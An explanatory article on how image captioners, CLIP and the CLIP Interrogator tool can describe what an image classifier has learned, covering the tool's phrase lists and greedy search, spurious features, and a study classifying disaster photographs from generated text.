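# Using image captioners and CLIP keywords to describe what a vision classifier has learned

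## Describing pictures and describing a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" or "hummingbird". It learns from labelled photographs. The best-known collection of these, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. A trained classifier outputs a label and some numbers but no reasons, so a description in words of what it has learned has to come from another source.

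One way to describe a classifier in words is to use models that connect images with language. CLIP scores how well a text fits an image, and a captioner such as BLIP writes a sentence about an image. CLIP Interrogator combines the two by starting with a caption and adding phrases that CLIP scores as close to the image. Running such tools on pictures connected with a class produces a class description, which is offered as an account of what the classifier associates with that class. The description may well fit the pictures, but whether it also fits the classifier depends mostly on where the pictures came from.

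### What a classifier computes

Most classifiers work in two stages. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. A final layer then turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In ResNet-50, a much-used network, there are 2,048 features $z_1, \dots, z_{2048}$, and the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum, a formula that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, take as their starting point:

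$$s_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{kj}\, z_j(x) + b_k$$

The weight $w_{kj}$ controls how much feature $j$ counts for or against class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Training determines all of these numbers.

In one sense, then, the rule is fully written down, but its features have no names. Each is computed from pixels through many layers of arithmetic, and nothing in training forces it to match a word like "fur". The 1,000 classes also share only 2,048 features, so the same feature is used for more than one class. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that in an earlier labelling effort, some features counted as part of the object for one class and as incidental for another.

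Broad generalisations have not held up well either. For years the standard view was that convolutional networks, which include ResNet-50, rely on texture where people rely on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by suppressing one kind of cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. A second ResNet-50, trained with a more modern recipe, kept 62%. Even the coarse question of which kind of cue a ResNet-50 relies on seems to have no single answer.

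Classifiers with the same accuracy can also have learned different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differently on stress tests, because of choices as arbitrary as the random seed.

Classifiers have this freedom partly because training images usually contain more than one feature that predicts the class. A spurious feature is one that tends to appear with a class in the training images but isn't part of it, such as water behind a waterbird. The Waterbirds dataset deliberately makes this problem severe. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, against 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these pictures correctly.

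Neuhaus and colleagues use "spurious" more narrowly. They call a feature "correlated" if it accompanies a class, spurious once the classifier has picked it up, and harmful once it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class. For example, bird feeders appear in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and the researchers found pictures of feeders with no hummingbird that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". They also measured how well a classifier's own confidence separates such misleading pictures from real members of the class, averaged over 100 classes, with 1 for perfect separation. Five classifiers trained on the same ImageNet data scored from 0.63 to 0.88, so they differ in how much they rely on features like the feeder.

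### How CLIP and captioners produce words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to vectors, called embeddings, in a single space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image and text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (they used 32,768) and compares every image with every text, giving $N \times N$ possible pairs. Contrastive training pushes the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs together and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs apart. This trains CLIP to match texts with images, but not to generate text.

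Closeness here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Writing $f_V(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $f_T(t)$ for that of text $t$, the CLIP similarity is

$$\cos(x,t) = \frac{f_V(x) \cdot f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert \, \lVert f_T(t)\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it doesn't depend on their lengths. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) gives CLIP's own score as this cosine times a learned scaling factor.

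To describe a picture with CLIP, a user supplies a list of texts, computes the similarity of each to the picture and keeps the text with the highest score. Radford and colleagues turn the scaled similarities into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. These probabilities can mislead because they only compare the texts on the list. At a scaling factor of 100, the maximum they allow, a text with similarity 0.30 gets about 148 times the probability of a text with 0.25. A text can therefore get a probability near 1 even if it describes the picture poorly, as long as the other texts score lower.

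If the list consists of class names, CLIP is itself a classifier. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. In a class description, CLIP instead supplies the words to describe another network.

A captioner has no list. In the model that Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, introduced, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes an embedding for each. A text decoder then writes the sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every step it takes in the image embeddings and the words so far, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole caption $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product

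$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x)$$

and training raises this product for the texts that accompany the training images. BLIP also has an encoder mode for matching images with texts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets beside the decoder mode; captioning needs the decoder.

Captions also depend on how words are picked from the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues compared beam search, which looks for the most probable caption, with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. Beam search gave "safe" captions of a kind common in the dataset, while sampling gave more varied captions with more errors. In one of their examples, the web text for a photograph gives the history of a castle built in 1180, and the captioner accurately describes the picture as "a large building with a lot of windows on it".

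The two methods fail differently. CLIP can return an odd or very specific phrase, but only if someone put it on the list, and it gives a score that can be compared across pictures. A captioner can combine words in ways that nobody writing a list thought of, but it tends to describe what captions usually mention. Both also make plain mistakes. For example, OpenAI, which built CLIP, reported in 2021 that it responds to writing in a picture as well as to the things pictured.

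### One image, a set of images, a rule

Suppose that the words are correct. They may still be correct about different things.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) use the western grebe, a water bird, to show how an explanation differs from a caption and a class definition. An ordinary caption might be "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which fits a Laysan albatross just as well. A definition of the class would list what western grebes have in common, whether or not it shows in the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues want an explanation to mention features that are visible in the picture and also set the class apart, such as the grebe's red eye.

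Yet the classifier may not have used even the red eye. "Generating Visual Explanations" acknowledges this and distinguishes "introspection", which explains how the model reached its output, from "justification", which explains why the output fits the visible evidence. The paper's system aims at justification.

For a class description, then, a phrase such as "red eye" or "snow" can describe

- one image, in which case it is enough to look at the image;
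- the images that share a label, in which case one has to count how often the thing appears, and preferably how often it appears elsewhere;
- the rule by which the classifier assigns the label, in which case one has to know how the scores change when the thing comes or goes.

A description that is true of the photographs may not be true of the classifier. Snow can appear in most husky photographs without affecting the husky score. A feature can also strongly affect the score while being rare in the photographs, as in the bird feeder example.

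### What happens if someone swaps the classifier

The simplest way to describe a class such as "husky" is to collect the photographs with that label, run a captioner and CLIP over them, and keep the most frequent words. The result depends only on the photographs, the labels, the captioner, CLIP and its list of phrases. Because this method never uses the classifier, the description would be the same for any classifier, even one with random weights, and can't be used to distinguish between them.

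Imagine two husky classifiers, one that relies on fur and one that relies on snow, and a collection of 100 husky photographs, 90 of them taken in snow. The description will mention thick fur and snow, and it will be accurate about the photographs. It is the same description for both classifiers, which agree on 90 of the 100 pictures and have nothing else in common:

| Photograph | Likely caption | Classifier relying on fur | Classifier relying on snow |
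|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | a husky standing in the snow | husky | husky |
| Husky on a beach | a husky on a beach | husky | not husky |
| Snowy field, no animal | a field covered in snow | not husky | husky |

The rows that separate the two are rare among photographs labelled "husky", and the last row cannot occur there at all.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, reports a real version of this case. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which the wolves stood on snow and the huskies did not (the reverse of the imagined case). On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Twelve mentioned snow or background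 as something the classifier might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which LIME computes by probing the classifier itself, 25 did. The sample is small and the same people answered twice, so some of the gain may come from a second look. Still, more than half of the students missed the rule at first, although they had both the pictures and the predictions, and a captioner given labelled photographs has no predictions to work from.

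The argument has a close precedent in work on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and looked at whether the maps changed. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly did. An edge detector, which has no access to any network, produced strikingly similar pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the data used for the test, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on redesigned tasks. It still accepts that a method can't help explain a model if its output is independent of that model. Saliency methods take the network as an input, so it took an experiment to find out whether their output depends on it. Captioning labelled photographs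 doesn't involve the classifier at all, so no experiment is needed to show that the captions are independent of it.

Because the classifier learned from these photographs, a description of what they have in common is a reasonable list of candidates for what it learned, and a good starting point for somebody who knows nothing about huskies. But the aim is to find out which candidates the classifier uses, and we can't tell that from the photographs alone. Fur and snow are both on the list, and which of them the classifier uses depends on the training recipe and sometimes on the random seed.

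Asking a more capable model does not help by itself. A modern vision-language model, shown a photograph and asked why a classifier called it a husky, would give a fluent answer. *CAuSE* (2025) notes that explanations prompted this way are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful to the classifier. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) raise the same objection to CLIP similarity in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. They call it "correlational" because it measures a match with the image, which does not establish whether the thing described drives the prediction.

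The clearest case is a classifier sabotaged with a trojan, a planted fault that a particular visual feature, the trigger, sets off. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. Inserting a small smiley-face patch into test images made the network label 95.8% of them "bullfrog", and the presence of a fork made it label images "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Ordinary photographs of bullfrogs contain no smiley faces, so their captions will be the same for the sabotaged network and the intact one. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that a method that works from a dataset cannot discover a trojan unless the dataset already contains the trigger.

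### Ways to bring the classifier in

The words can carry information about the classifier only if the classifier affects some part of the procedure. There are four main ways to arrange this.

One can sort the photographs by whether the classifier labels them correctly. In the imagined case, the snow classifier mislabels the ten huskies without snow and the fur classifier mislabels none of them, so comparing correctly and incorrectly labeled photographs gives different results for the two. Sorting by predicted label works the same way but is less informative, because an accurate classifier's predictions nearly match the original labels. Errors can also reveal only features that vary within the collection.

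Another way is to make new images instead of selecting existing ones. Activation maximisation makes an image that raises a chosen output $a$ of the classifier as far as possible. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes how a small change to each pixel would change $a$ and adjusts the image in the direction that raises it.

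$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also explains that this is the same kind of calculation as in training, except that the pixels change while the network's weights stay frozen. A different classifier gives different gradients and hence, in general, a different image. The trigger doesn't have to be in any dataset. However, the plain procedure often produces high-frequency noise that scores highly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, but then part of what appears comes from the constraints. The describing model also still has only the picture as input. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible.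 A caption that names both doesn't show which one caused the response.

A third option is to replace CLIP's image embedding with the classifier's internal features, after fitting a map between the two spaces. This is an improvement because the text then depends on what the classifier computed for the image. But features can encode things that hardly affect the class score, so Yamauchi and colleagues also measure how much the score rises when the features move in the direction of a given phrase.

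Finally, one can treat the words as a hypothesis and test it on the classifier. If the description includes "snow", one can find or make pictures with and without snow that are otherwise as similar as possible, and compare their husky scores. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates this cycle with an agent that proposes attributes, designs tests, revises its proposal based on the results, and then checks its conclusion against the classifier's behaviour on new images. The source of the words then matters little, even if it is a captioner with no access to the classifier, because the test will give different results for the fur classifier and the snow classifier.

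## How CLIP Interrogator builds its phrases

CLIP Interrogator is a free program that turns an image into a prompt, the text from which an image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture. A developer who goes by pharmapsychotic started it as the code repository *clip-interrogator* on 9 August 2022, about two weeks before Stable Diffusion's public release. Users of image generators were learning by trial and error which wordings gave which pictures. With CLIP Interrogator, they could supply a picture and get words that might produce more like it. Its page on PyPI, Python's public package index, describes it as a "prompt engineering tool" and doesn't mention classifiers.

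A good prompt leads the generator to a similar picture, but it doesn't have to describe the picture accurately. For example, "trending on Artstation", which refers to a website for artists, describes nothing visible but may change what a generator draws. The first version of CLIP Interrogator was closer to a tool for studying CLIP, since it showed how different CLIP models rank terms for an image. According to *CLIP Interrogator 2.2* (pharmapsychotic, 2023), version 2 specialises in "nice prompts" for Stable Diffusion.

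No paper describes how CLIP Interrogator builds its phrases. Udo and Koshinaka (2023) used the tool to classify disaster photographs from text alone in *Image Captioners Sometimes Tell More Than Images They See*, and noted that they had to infer how it works from its code and behaviour. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) contains the same remark. The account below follows the public code of version 2.0 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and then describes what later versions changed.

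### The phrase lists

CLIP can't generate text, so every phrase it contributes comes from one of five lists. Four are text files that pharmapsychotic published in *CLIP-Interrogator*, and the code builds the fifth from the names of 18 websites.

| List | What it holds | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavors | objects, scenes, styles, artists' names | collapsed building | 1.8 MB |
| Artists | each name twice, after "by" and after "inspired by" | by Makoto Shinkai | 82.5 kB |
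| Movements | schools and kinds of art | generative art | 2.68 kB |
| Mediums | what the picture is made with | digital art | 1.61 kB |
| Trending sites | each site's name in four forms | behance contest winner | 72 phrases |

The "flavors" list contains style terms, as its name suggests, but it also supplies most of the words for things. Udo and Koshinaka say it has about 100,000 entries, including "motorcycle", "building" and "young woman" as well as "photo-realistic" and the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. Its file is about twenty times as large as the files for the other three lists combined.

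All five lists serve people who make pictures. *Promptify* (2023) describes a system that suggests keywords from the same lists to help users refine prompts, and it names the restricted set of artists and keywords as a limitation. For a class description, the more serious gap is in visible features. Nobody compiled the lists to cover the parts of birds or the backgrounds of dog photographs, so whether a given feature has an entry is partly luck.

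### From picture to prompt

In outline, version 2.0 does the following. Here `cos` is the CLIP similarity between the image and a text.

```
prompt = BLIP caption of the image
best   = cos(image, prompt)

take the top-ranked medium, artist, site and movement
try all 16 ways of adding some, all or none of them to the caption
if the best of these scores above best:
    prompt, best = that text, its similarity

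shortlist = about 2,000 top-ranked flavors
repeat at most 25 times:
    for every f in shortlist: score cos(image, prompt + ", " + f)
    if any of these texts is too long for CLIP: stop
    f = the flavor with the highest score
    if that score is not above best: stop
    prompt, best = prompt + ", " + f, that score
    remove f from shortlist
return prompt
```

The caption has between 5 and 20 tokens. BLIP writes it with beam search, which extends several partial captions at each step, keeps the most probable ones and returns the best complete caption. Version 2.0 keeps three partial captions, or "beams". The notebook for version 2.2 keeps 64, so it searches more thoroughly for a probable caption, though a more probable caption isn't necessarily more detailed. Neither version samples randomly, so each always gives the same picture the same caption.

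Next, CLIP computes an embedding of the picture. The program has already stored the embeddings of all the phrases, so ranking them takes only one dot product per phrase. At this stage, the program scores each phrase on its own, without the caption.

To rank a long list, CLIP Interrogator splits it into blocks of 2,048 phrases, picks the best from each block and ranks those again. With 100,000 flavors there are 49 blocks, and the program keeps 41 phrases from each, or 2,009 in total. It drops a phrase ranked 42nd in its block even if that phrase would have ranked first in another block, so the shortlist is close to the 2,009 best matches but not identical to them.

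The later steps score whole prompts. Writing $t$ for the current prompt and $t \oplus p$ for the same prompt with a comma and the phrase $p$ at the end, the program accepts the best $p$ of a round only if

$$\cos(x,\, t \oplus p) > \cos(x,\, t)$$

CLIP's text encoder produces one vector for the entire prompt. Adding a phrase changes the vector's direction slightly, and CLIP Interrogator checks whether this brings it closer to the direction of the image's vector. How much a phrase improves the match therefore depends on what the prompt already contains. The search is greedy, adding the best next phrase in each round and never removing an earlier one, so another set of phrases might have scored higher.

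The chain ends when the best remaining phrase fails to raise the similarity, when the chain reaches its maximum of 25 phrases, or when the text becomes too long. CLIP's standard text encoder accepts up to 77 tokens, including a marker at each end. CLIP Interrogator 2.0 encodes all the candidates of a round in one call, which fails if any of them is over the limit. A single long phrase on the shortlist can therefore end the chain while shorter ones would still fit.

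This is slow because 25 rounds of 2,000 candidates require encoding about 50,000 texts for one picture. Later interfaces let the user set the maximum. When the user zolax asked in *Best mode max flavors?* which numbers work well, the developer answered "The more the better!" and suggested 32, since the chain stops growing when it runs out of room or no candidate improves it.

The acceptance rule also became looser. RunComfy's *CLIP_Interrogator* page, which documents a plug-in that follows the later code, gives a default minimum of 8 phrases and a maximum of 32. Until the later chain reaches its minimum, it keeps adding the best available phrase even when that phrase lowers the similarity. It then returns the highest-scoring prompt it found along the way. A phrase that lowered the score can remain in the result if the phrases after it more than made up the loss.

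### A worked example

Our example is a photograph of one husky with a red collar, standing in the snow in front of some fir trees. BLIP's caption is "a husky standing in the snow". To keep the table small, we assume that none of the 16 combinations improved on the caption and that the shortlist holds only five flavors. All the similarities are invented.

| Phrase added to the prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
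|---|---|---|---|---|
| (similarity to beat) | 0.262 | 0.279 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| snowy forest | 0.279, accepted | | | |
| thick fur | 0.271 | 0.286, accepted | | |
| sled race | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.287, accepted | |
| wolf pack | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| oil painting | 0.243 | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.265 |

In round 1, four of the five phrases would raise the score above the caption's 0.262, and CLIP Interrogator adds "snowy forest" because it raises the score most. It then tests each remaining phrase again, appended to the longer prompt. In round 4, even the best candidate would lower the score from 0.287 to 0.286, so the chain stops. The result is "a husky standing in the snow, snowy forest, thick fur, sled race".

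There is no sled in the photograph. The phrase was added for a gain of only 0.001 because the rule has no minimum gain. On the web, pictures of huskies in snow often come with text about sled races, so the words can turn the prompt's vector slightly towards such a picture even if it shows no race. This kind of error is more likely in the real program than in the example, because the program takes the highest of about 2,000 scores in each round, and the highest of many similar scores is often highest by chance.

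In round 1, "wolf pack" would have raised the similarity by 0.012, twelve times the gain from adding "sled race" in a later round. But "wolf pack" never entered the prompt, because other phrases had already supplied most of what it could add. So if a phrase is missing from the output, we can't conclude that CLIP scored it as a poor match.

The red collar is missing because neither the caption nor any phrase on the shortlist mentioned it. CLIP Interrogator copies every word after the caption from its lists, and it doesn't use a classifier at any step.

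Real outputs contain the same kinds of error. Replicate, a site that runs models for a fee, shows an example from March 2023. The caption is "a collage of people with different facial expressions", and the phrases after it include "unclipped fingernails", "mad old bald zombie" and "philip selway (drums)", which names Radiohead's drummer. The image's file name describes a dream about losing one's teeth, but the output doesn't mention teeth.

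Another output on Replicate, from a faster variant of the tool, is for a painting of a yellow car in front of a house. Six of the eight added phrases name the animation director Makoto Shinkai, in wordings such as "in style of makoto shinkai" and "makoto shinkai art style". After accepting a phrase, the program removes only that exact phrase from the shortlist, so near-copies stay available and each can bring another small gain. These near-copies use up the 77 tokens, and anyone who counts keywords over a whole class has to merge them first. One of the six ends in "—h 2160", which looks like an image-height setting from somebody's prompt, so part of the list probably came from people's prompts with little cleaning.

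### Modes and settings

The procedure above is the "best" mode. The later library offers three more:

- Classic mode writes the caption, then the top medium, artist, site and movement, then the top flavors, in a fixed order.
- Fast mode merges the five lists and adds the phrases that rank highest on their own.
- Negative mode chains together phrases that match the picture badly. Image generators accept a "negative prompt" of things to keep out, and this mode helps to write one.

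According to Replicate's *CLIP Interrogator (for faster inference)*, best mode takes 10 to 20 seconds. Classic and fast modes avoid the long chain because they don't test whether a phrase improves the prompt, so they add phrases even if none fits. For example, classic mode will name an artist for a snapshot of a dog.

Still, fast mode has an advantage for describing a class. It ranks each phrase by its own similarity to the picture, so the ranking doesn't depend on the caption or the phrases chosen earlier. The later demo on Hugging Face adds an "Analyze" tab, which shows the top five entries from each list with their similarities. These similarities can be averaged over a few hundred photographs. Phrases from best mode are harder to compare because, as the worked example shows, the same phrase can match two pictures equally well but enter only one of the prompts.

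The maximum number of phrases also differs between versions. It is 25 in the developer's code for version 2.0. In *CLIP Interrogator 2.1*, a third-party demo on Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion 2.0, the slider starts at 4 and the list of candidates is shortened to 512. The slider in the 2.2 notebook's interface starts at 16. Readers therefore can't tell from the tool's name alone how long or how selective the output was.

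Users can also choose the CLIP model. The documentation recommends OpenAI's ViT-L-14 for Stable Diffusion 1 and ViT-H-14, trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, for Stable Diffusion 2, because each generator contains a CLIP text encoder and the prompt should suit it. *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which also uses CLIP to guide word choice, reports worse results when its CLIP model differed from the generator's. A class description isn't written for a generator, so there is no encoder to match, but the choice still matters because another CLIP model can rank the same list differently.

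From version 0.6.0 on, users can rank their own terms. They list the terms in a text file, one per line, load it into a `LabelTable`, and ask for those closest to the picture. They can switch BLIP off for this. A researcher studying a dog class could list coats, collars, leashes and backgrounds and leave out the artists and websites, which removes much of the irrelevant output. The ranking still returns a top term when nothing on the list is in the picture, so researchers need to compare the similarities with others, for instance those for pictures of other classes.

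### What the caption adds and what the keywords add

Only the caption has grammar, so it can state that a car is parked in front of a house. The lists mostly supply fragments separated by commas, and nothing connects "red" in one phrase to "car" in another. The keywords add style and setting, and sometimes content that the caption missed. Udo and Koshinaka show a photograph of earthquake damage whose keywords include "earthquake", "collapsed building", "akira movie style" and "videogame still". The first two would help explain what the photograph shows. Udo and Koshinaka suggest that the other two would be good clues for Stable Diffusion.

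Kim and colleagues measured what the keywords contribute to a prompt. They sampled 100 pictures from each of four collections and captioned them with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images. They then used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures from the captions, with and without CLIP Interrogator's keywords, and compared each new picture with the original by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. They used a larger CLIP model for this comparison than for choosing the keywords.

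| Original pictures | Caption alone | With CLIP Interrogator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (images from the web) | 0.513 | 0.540 | 0.027 |
| MS COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.642 | 0.685 | 0.043 |
| Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.048 |
| Lexica (AI-generated art) | 0.580 | 0.762 | 0.182 |

The keywords helped everywhere, but the gain on AI-generated art was about four times as large as on everyday photographs. This fits the keyword lists, which are full of artists and styles. Some of the gain may come from length, since the captions had 32 tokens and the extended prompts had about 77.

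The same experiment also used BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts using a language model's embeddings. Its precision is roughly the share of a generated text that has a counterpart in a reference text, and its recall is roughly the share of the reference that the generated text covers. For the everyday photographs, the references are captions written by people. Adding the keywords lowered precision from 0.914 to 0.794 and recall from 0.918 to 0.898. The keywords brought the text no closer to the human captions, though they might be true details that people left out. Image classes such as "husky" consist mostly of photographs, so this result is more relevant to class descriptions than the large gain on art.

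Most of the improvement over the caption alone seems to come from the first few keywords. *Stable Diffusion*, a student project by Bhatia, Sriram and Shenoy at the University of British Columbia, tried to recover the prompts behind AI-generated pictures and scored each guess by its similarity to the true prompt. BLIP's caption alone scored 0.414. Adding one flavor, one medium and one movement raised the score to 0.451, and a second flavor raised it to 0.458. A third flavor changed it by only 0.0001. The project added the top-ranked phrases directly, without the greedy test, and left out artists, so the scores reflect fast mode more closely than best mode.

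### Later variants and successors

Most later versions replace one of the two models or lengthen the lists. Version 0.6.0 of the library can caption with BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP that connects an image encoder to a large language model. The developer labelled that version a work in progress, and as of October 2024 the repository had not changed since May.

A variant from January 2025, zer0int's *CLIP-Interrogator-LongCLIP-hallucinwords*, offers a choice of captioners and supports Long-CLIP, whose text encoder accepts 248 tokens instead of 77. The higher limit allows finer detail, but it also lets in more phrases that add only a tiny gain in similarity, which the shorter limit would have cut off. The variant can also use words obtained from CLIP itself by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a text to raise its similarity to an image. Many of these aren't words in any language, and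 zer0int warns that the list is unfiltered and contains offensive ones. They extend the vocabulary beyond lists written by people, but nobody can interpret some of them with confidence.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, have largely replaced CLIP Interrogator for its original purpose of writing prompts. The image generator Ideogram has a "Describe" button that writes a caption of an uploaded picture into the prompt box. On Replicate, LLaVA-13b has 36.8 million runs, according to the site's list of image-to-text models, while the developer's hosted version of CLIP Interrogator has 4.9 million, according to pharmapsychotic's *clip-interrogator* page. Run counts are a rough guide, since people use LLaVA for much besides prompts.

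Direct comparisons are more mixed. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of recovering a prompt on five collections of pictures. By CLIP similarity between the original and the regenerated image, CLIP Interrogator beat two more recent research methods on all five, including the one by Kim and colleagues. But the paper also found that plain instructions to a strong vision-language model could match or outperform the specialised methods. This baseline had an advantage because it used generated images to choose a prompt, which CLIP Interrogator does not do. The model, Qwen3-VL, wrote 60 prompts per picture, and the researchers kept the one whose generated images came closest to the original.

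Researchers still use the tool as a baseline. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), on recovering the prompts behind other people's images, tests it alongside a vision-language model. The paper's overview includes five earlier methods and marks only CLIP Interrogator as recovering "modifiers", the style terms that follow the main description. Artists can also run the tool as a plug-in, and RunComfy's *Clip Interrogator* page documents one with the same four modes.

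A multimodal language model usually describes a single picture more readably than CLIP with a fixed list of phrases, and it can mention a detail, such as a red collar, that isn't on the list. But across a thousand pictures it may describe the same collar in dozens of ways, and it doesn't normally give each phrase a similarity score. CLIP with a fixed list is still useful for comparing sets of pictures because it uses the same wording every time and scores every phrase for every picture, including pictures the phrase doesn't fit.

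## How much of a class the phrases capture

If the words from CLIP Interrogator capture what is typical of a class, they should be enough to identify the class. Udo and Koshinaka tested this on photographs of disasters by turning each photograph into text and training a language model to classify the text alone.

### Classifying disaster photographs from text

The photographs come from CrisisNLP, a collection that Alam, Ofli and colleagues gathered mostly from social media for *Deep Learning Benchmarks and Datasets for Social Media Image Classification* (2020). Udo and Koshinaka used two of its tasks. The first has seven classes (earthquake, fire, flood, hurricane, landslide, other disaster and not disaster), with 12,724 training pictures and 3,213 test pictures. The second has three levels of damage (severe, mild, and little or none), with 26,898 training pictures and 5,100 test pictures.

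They compared three sources of text: a small older captioner called InceptionV3+RNN, BLIP, and CLIP Interrogator 2.2. None had been trained on the disaster data. For each source, they trained BERT, a language model, to predict the class labels from the texts. They also trained several image classifiers on the photographs. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Classifier | Disaster type | Damage level |
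|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 on images | 69.79% | 73.37% |
| Best EfficientNet on images | 76.48% | 76.84% |
| BERT on InceptionV3+RNN captions | 42.40% | 52.36% |
| BERT on BLIP captions | 71.14% | 72.17% |
| BERT on CLIP Interrogator text | 85.28% | 78.67% |

The largest class makes up 29% of the photographs in the first task and 43% in the second, by Alam and colleagues' counts. A program that always guessed the largest class would therefore score only about ten points lower than BERT with the older captions.

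The most useful comparison here is between BLIP and CLIP Interrogator, because their texts differ mainly in the added phrases. CLIP Interrogator's text starts with a BLIP caption, and Udo and Koshinaka gave the standalone BLIP the same settings. The phrases cut errors on disaster types by about half, from 28.9% to 14.7%, and errors on damage levels by just under a quarter. One likely reason for the smaller gain on damage levels is that the phrases mostly name things and styles, whereas damage is a matter of degree. Alam and colleagues also found that image classifiers often confuse the middle damage level with the other two.

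Disaster types suit this method unusually well. The labelling instructions for "earthquake" mention damaged or destroyed buildings, fractured houses and ruptured ground, so a phrase like "collapsed building" nearly repeats the definition. Udo and Koshinaka expect that a human face would be much harder to describe.

### What the accuracy shows

The added phrases carry information about the class. But BERT extracted it after training on thousands of labelled texts, and nobody tested whether a person could do the same.

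The difference matters because a phrase can be informative without being true. Udo and Koshinaka call two of the phrases for the earthquake photograph, "akira movie style" and "videogame still", completely irrelevant, and they are irrelevant as descriptions. But *Akira* is an animated film with scenes of a ruined Tokyo, so if CLIP tends to match "akira movie style" with wrecked cities, BERT could learn to treat the phrase as evidence of an earthquake. A person reading the same text would either ignore the phrase or be misled by it.

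The paper's title, *Image Captioners Sometimes Tell More Than Images They See*, can't be literally true. The text is computed from the picture, so it can't contain more information about the class than the picture does. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality. With $Y$ for the class, $X$ for the picture and $T$ for the text, and $I$ for the information that one carries about another,

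$$I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X)$$

The text can make the information easier to use. The versions of CLIP used in CLIP Interrogator have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alam and colleagues count 2.2 million parameters in MobileNetV2 and 7.8 million in one of the EfficientNets. So the experiment compares a large vision model, whose output passes through words, with much smaller ones. Udo and Koshinaka didn't include a better control, a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings, which would show how much information converting the images to words loses.

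Udo and Koshinaka's image classifiers may also have been weaker than necessary. Their EfficientNet-B1 classified disaster types with 75.05% accuracy, while Alam and colleagues' version of the same network had a weighted F1 score of 0.816. Weighted F1 is usually close to accuracy, though the two groups split the data slightly differently. If 0.816 corresponds to about 82% accuracy, CLIP Interrogator's lead over the image classifier shrinks from nine points to three or four. On damage levels, the two groups' results agree well.

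Later work with stronger image models supports the same conclusion. *Reading Is Believing* repeated the two tasks with vision transformers, which did better than the older ResNet, especially on disaster types. In *DamageArbiter* (2026), which rates disaster damage in street-view pictures, an image-only vision transformer reached 74.33%, while a CLIP model given both the picture and a human-written description reached 74.22%. The data and descriptions differ from those of the 2023 experiment, but the result suggests that words don't help much once the image classifier is good enough.

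Udo and Koshinaka also combined the two kinds of classifier. Each outputs a probability for every class, and they took a weighted average of the image classifier's probabilities $y^{(I)}$ and the text classifier's $y^{(T)}$:

$$y = (1-w)\,y^{(I)} + w\,y^{(T)}$$

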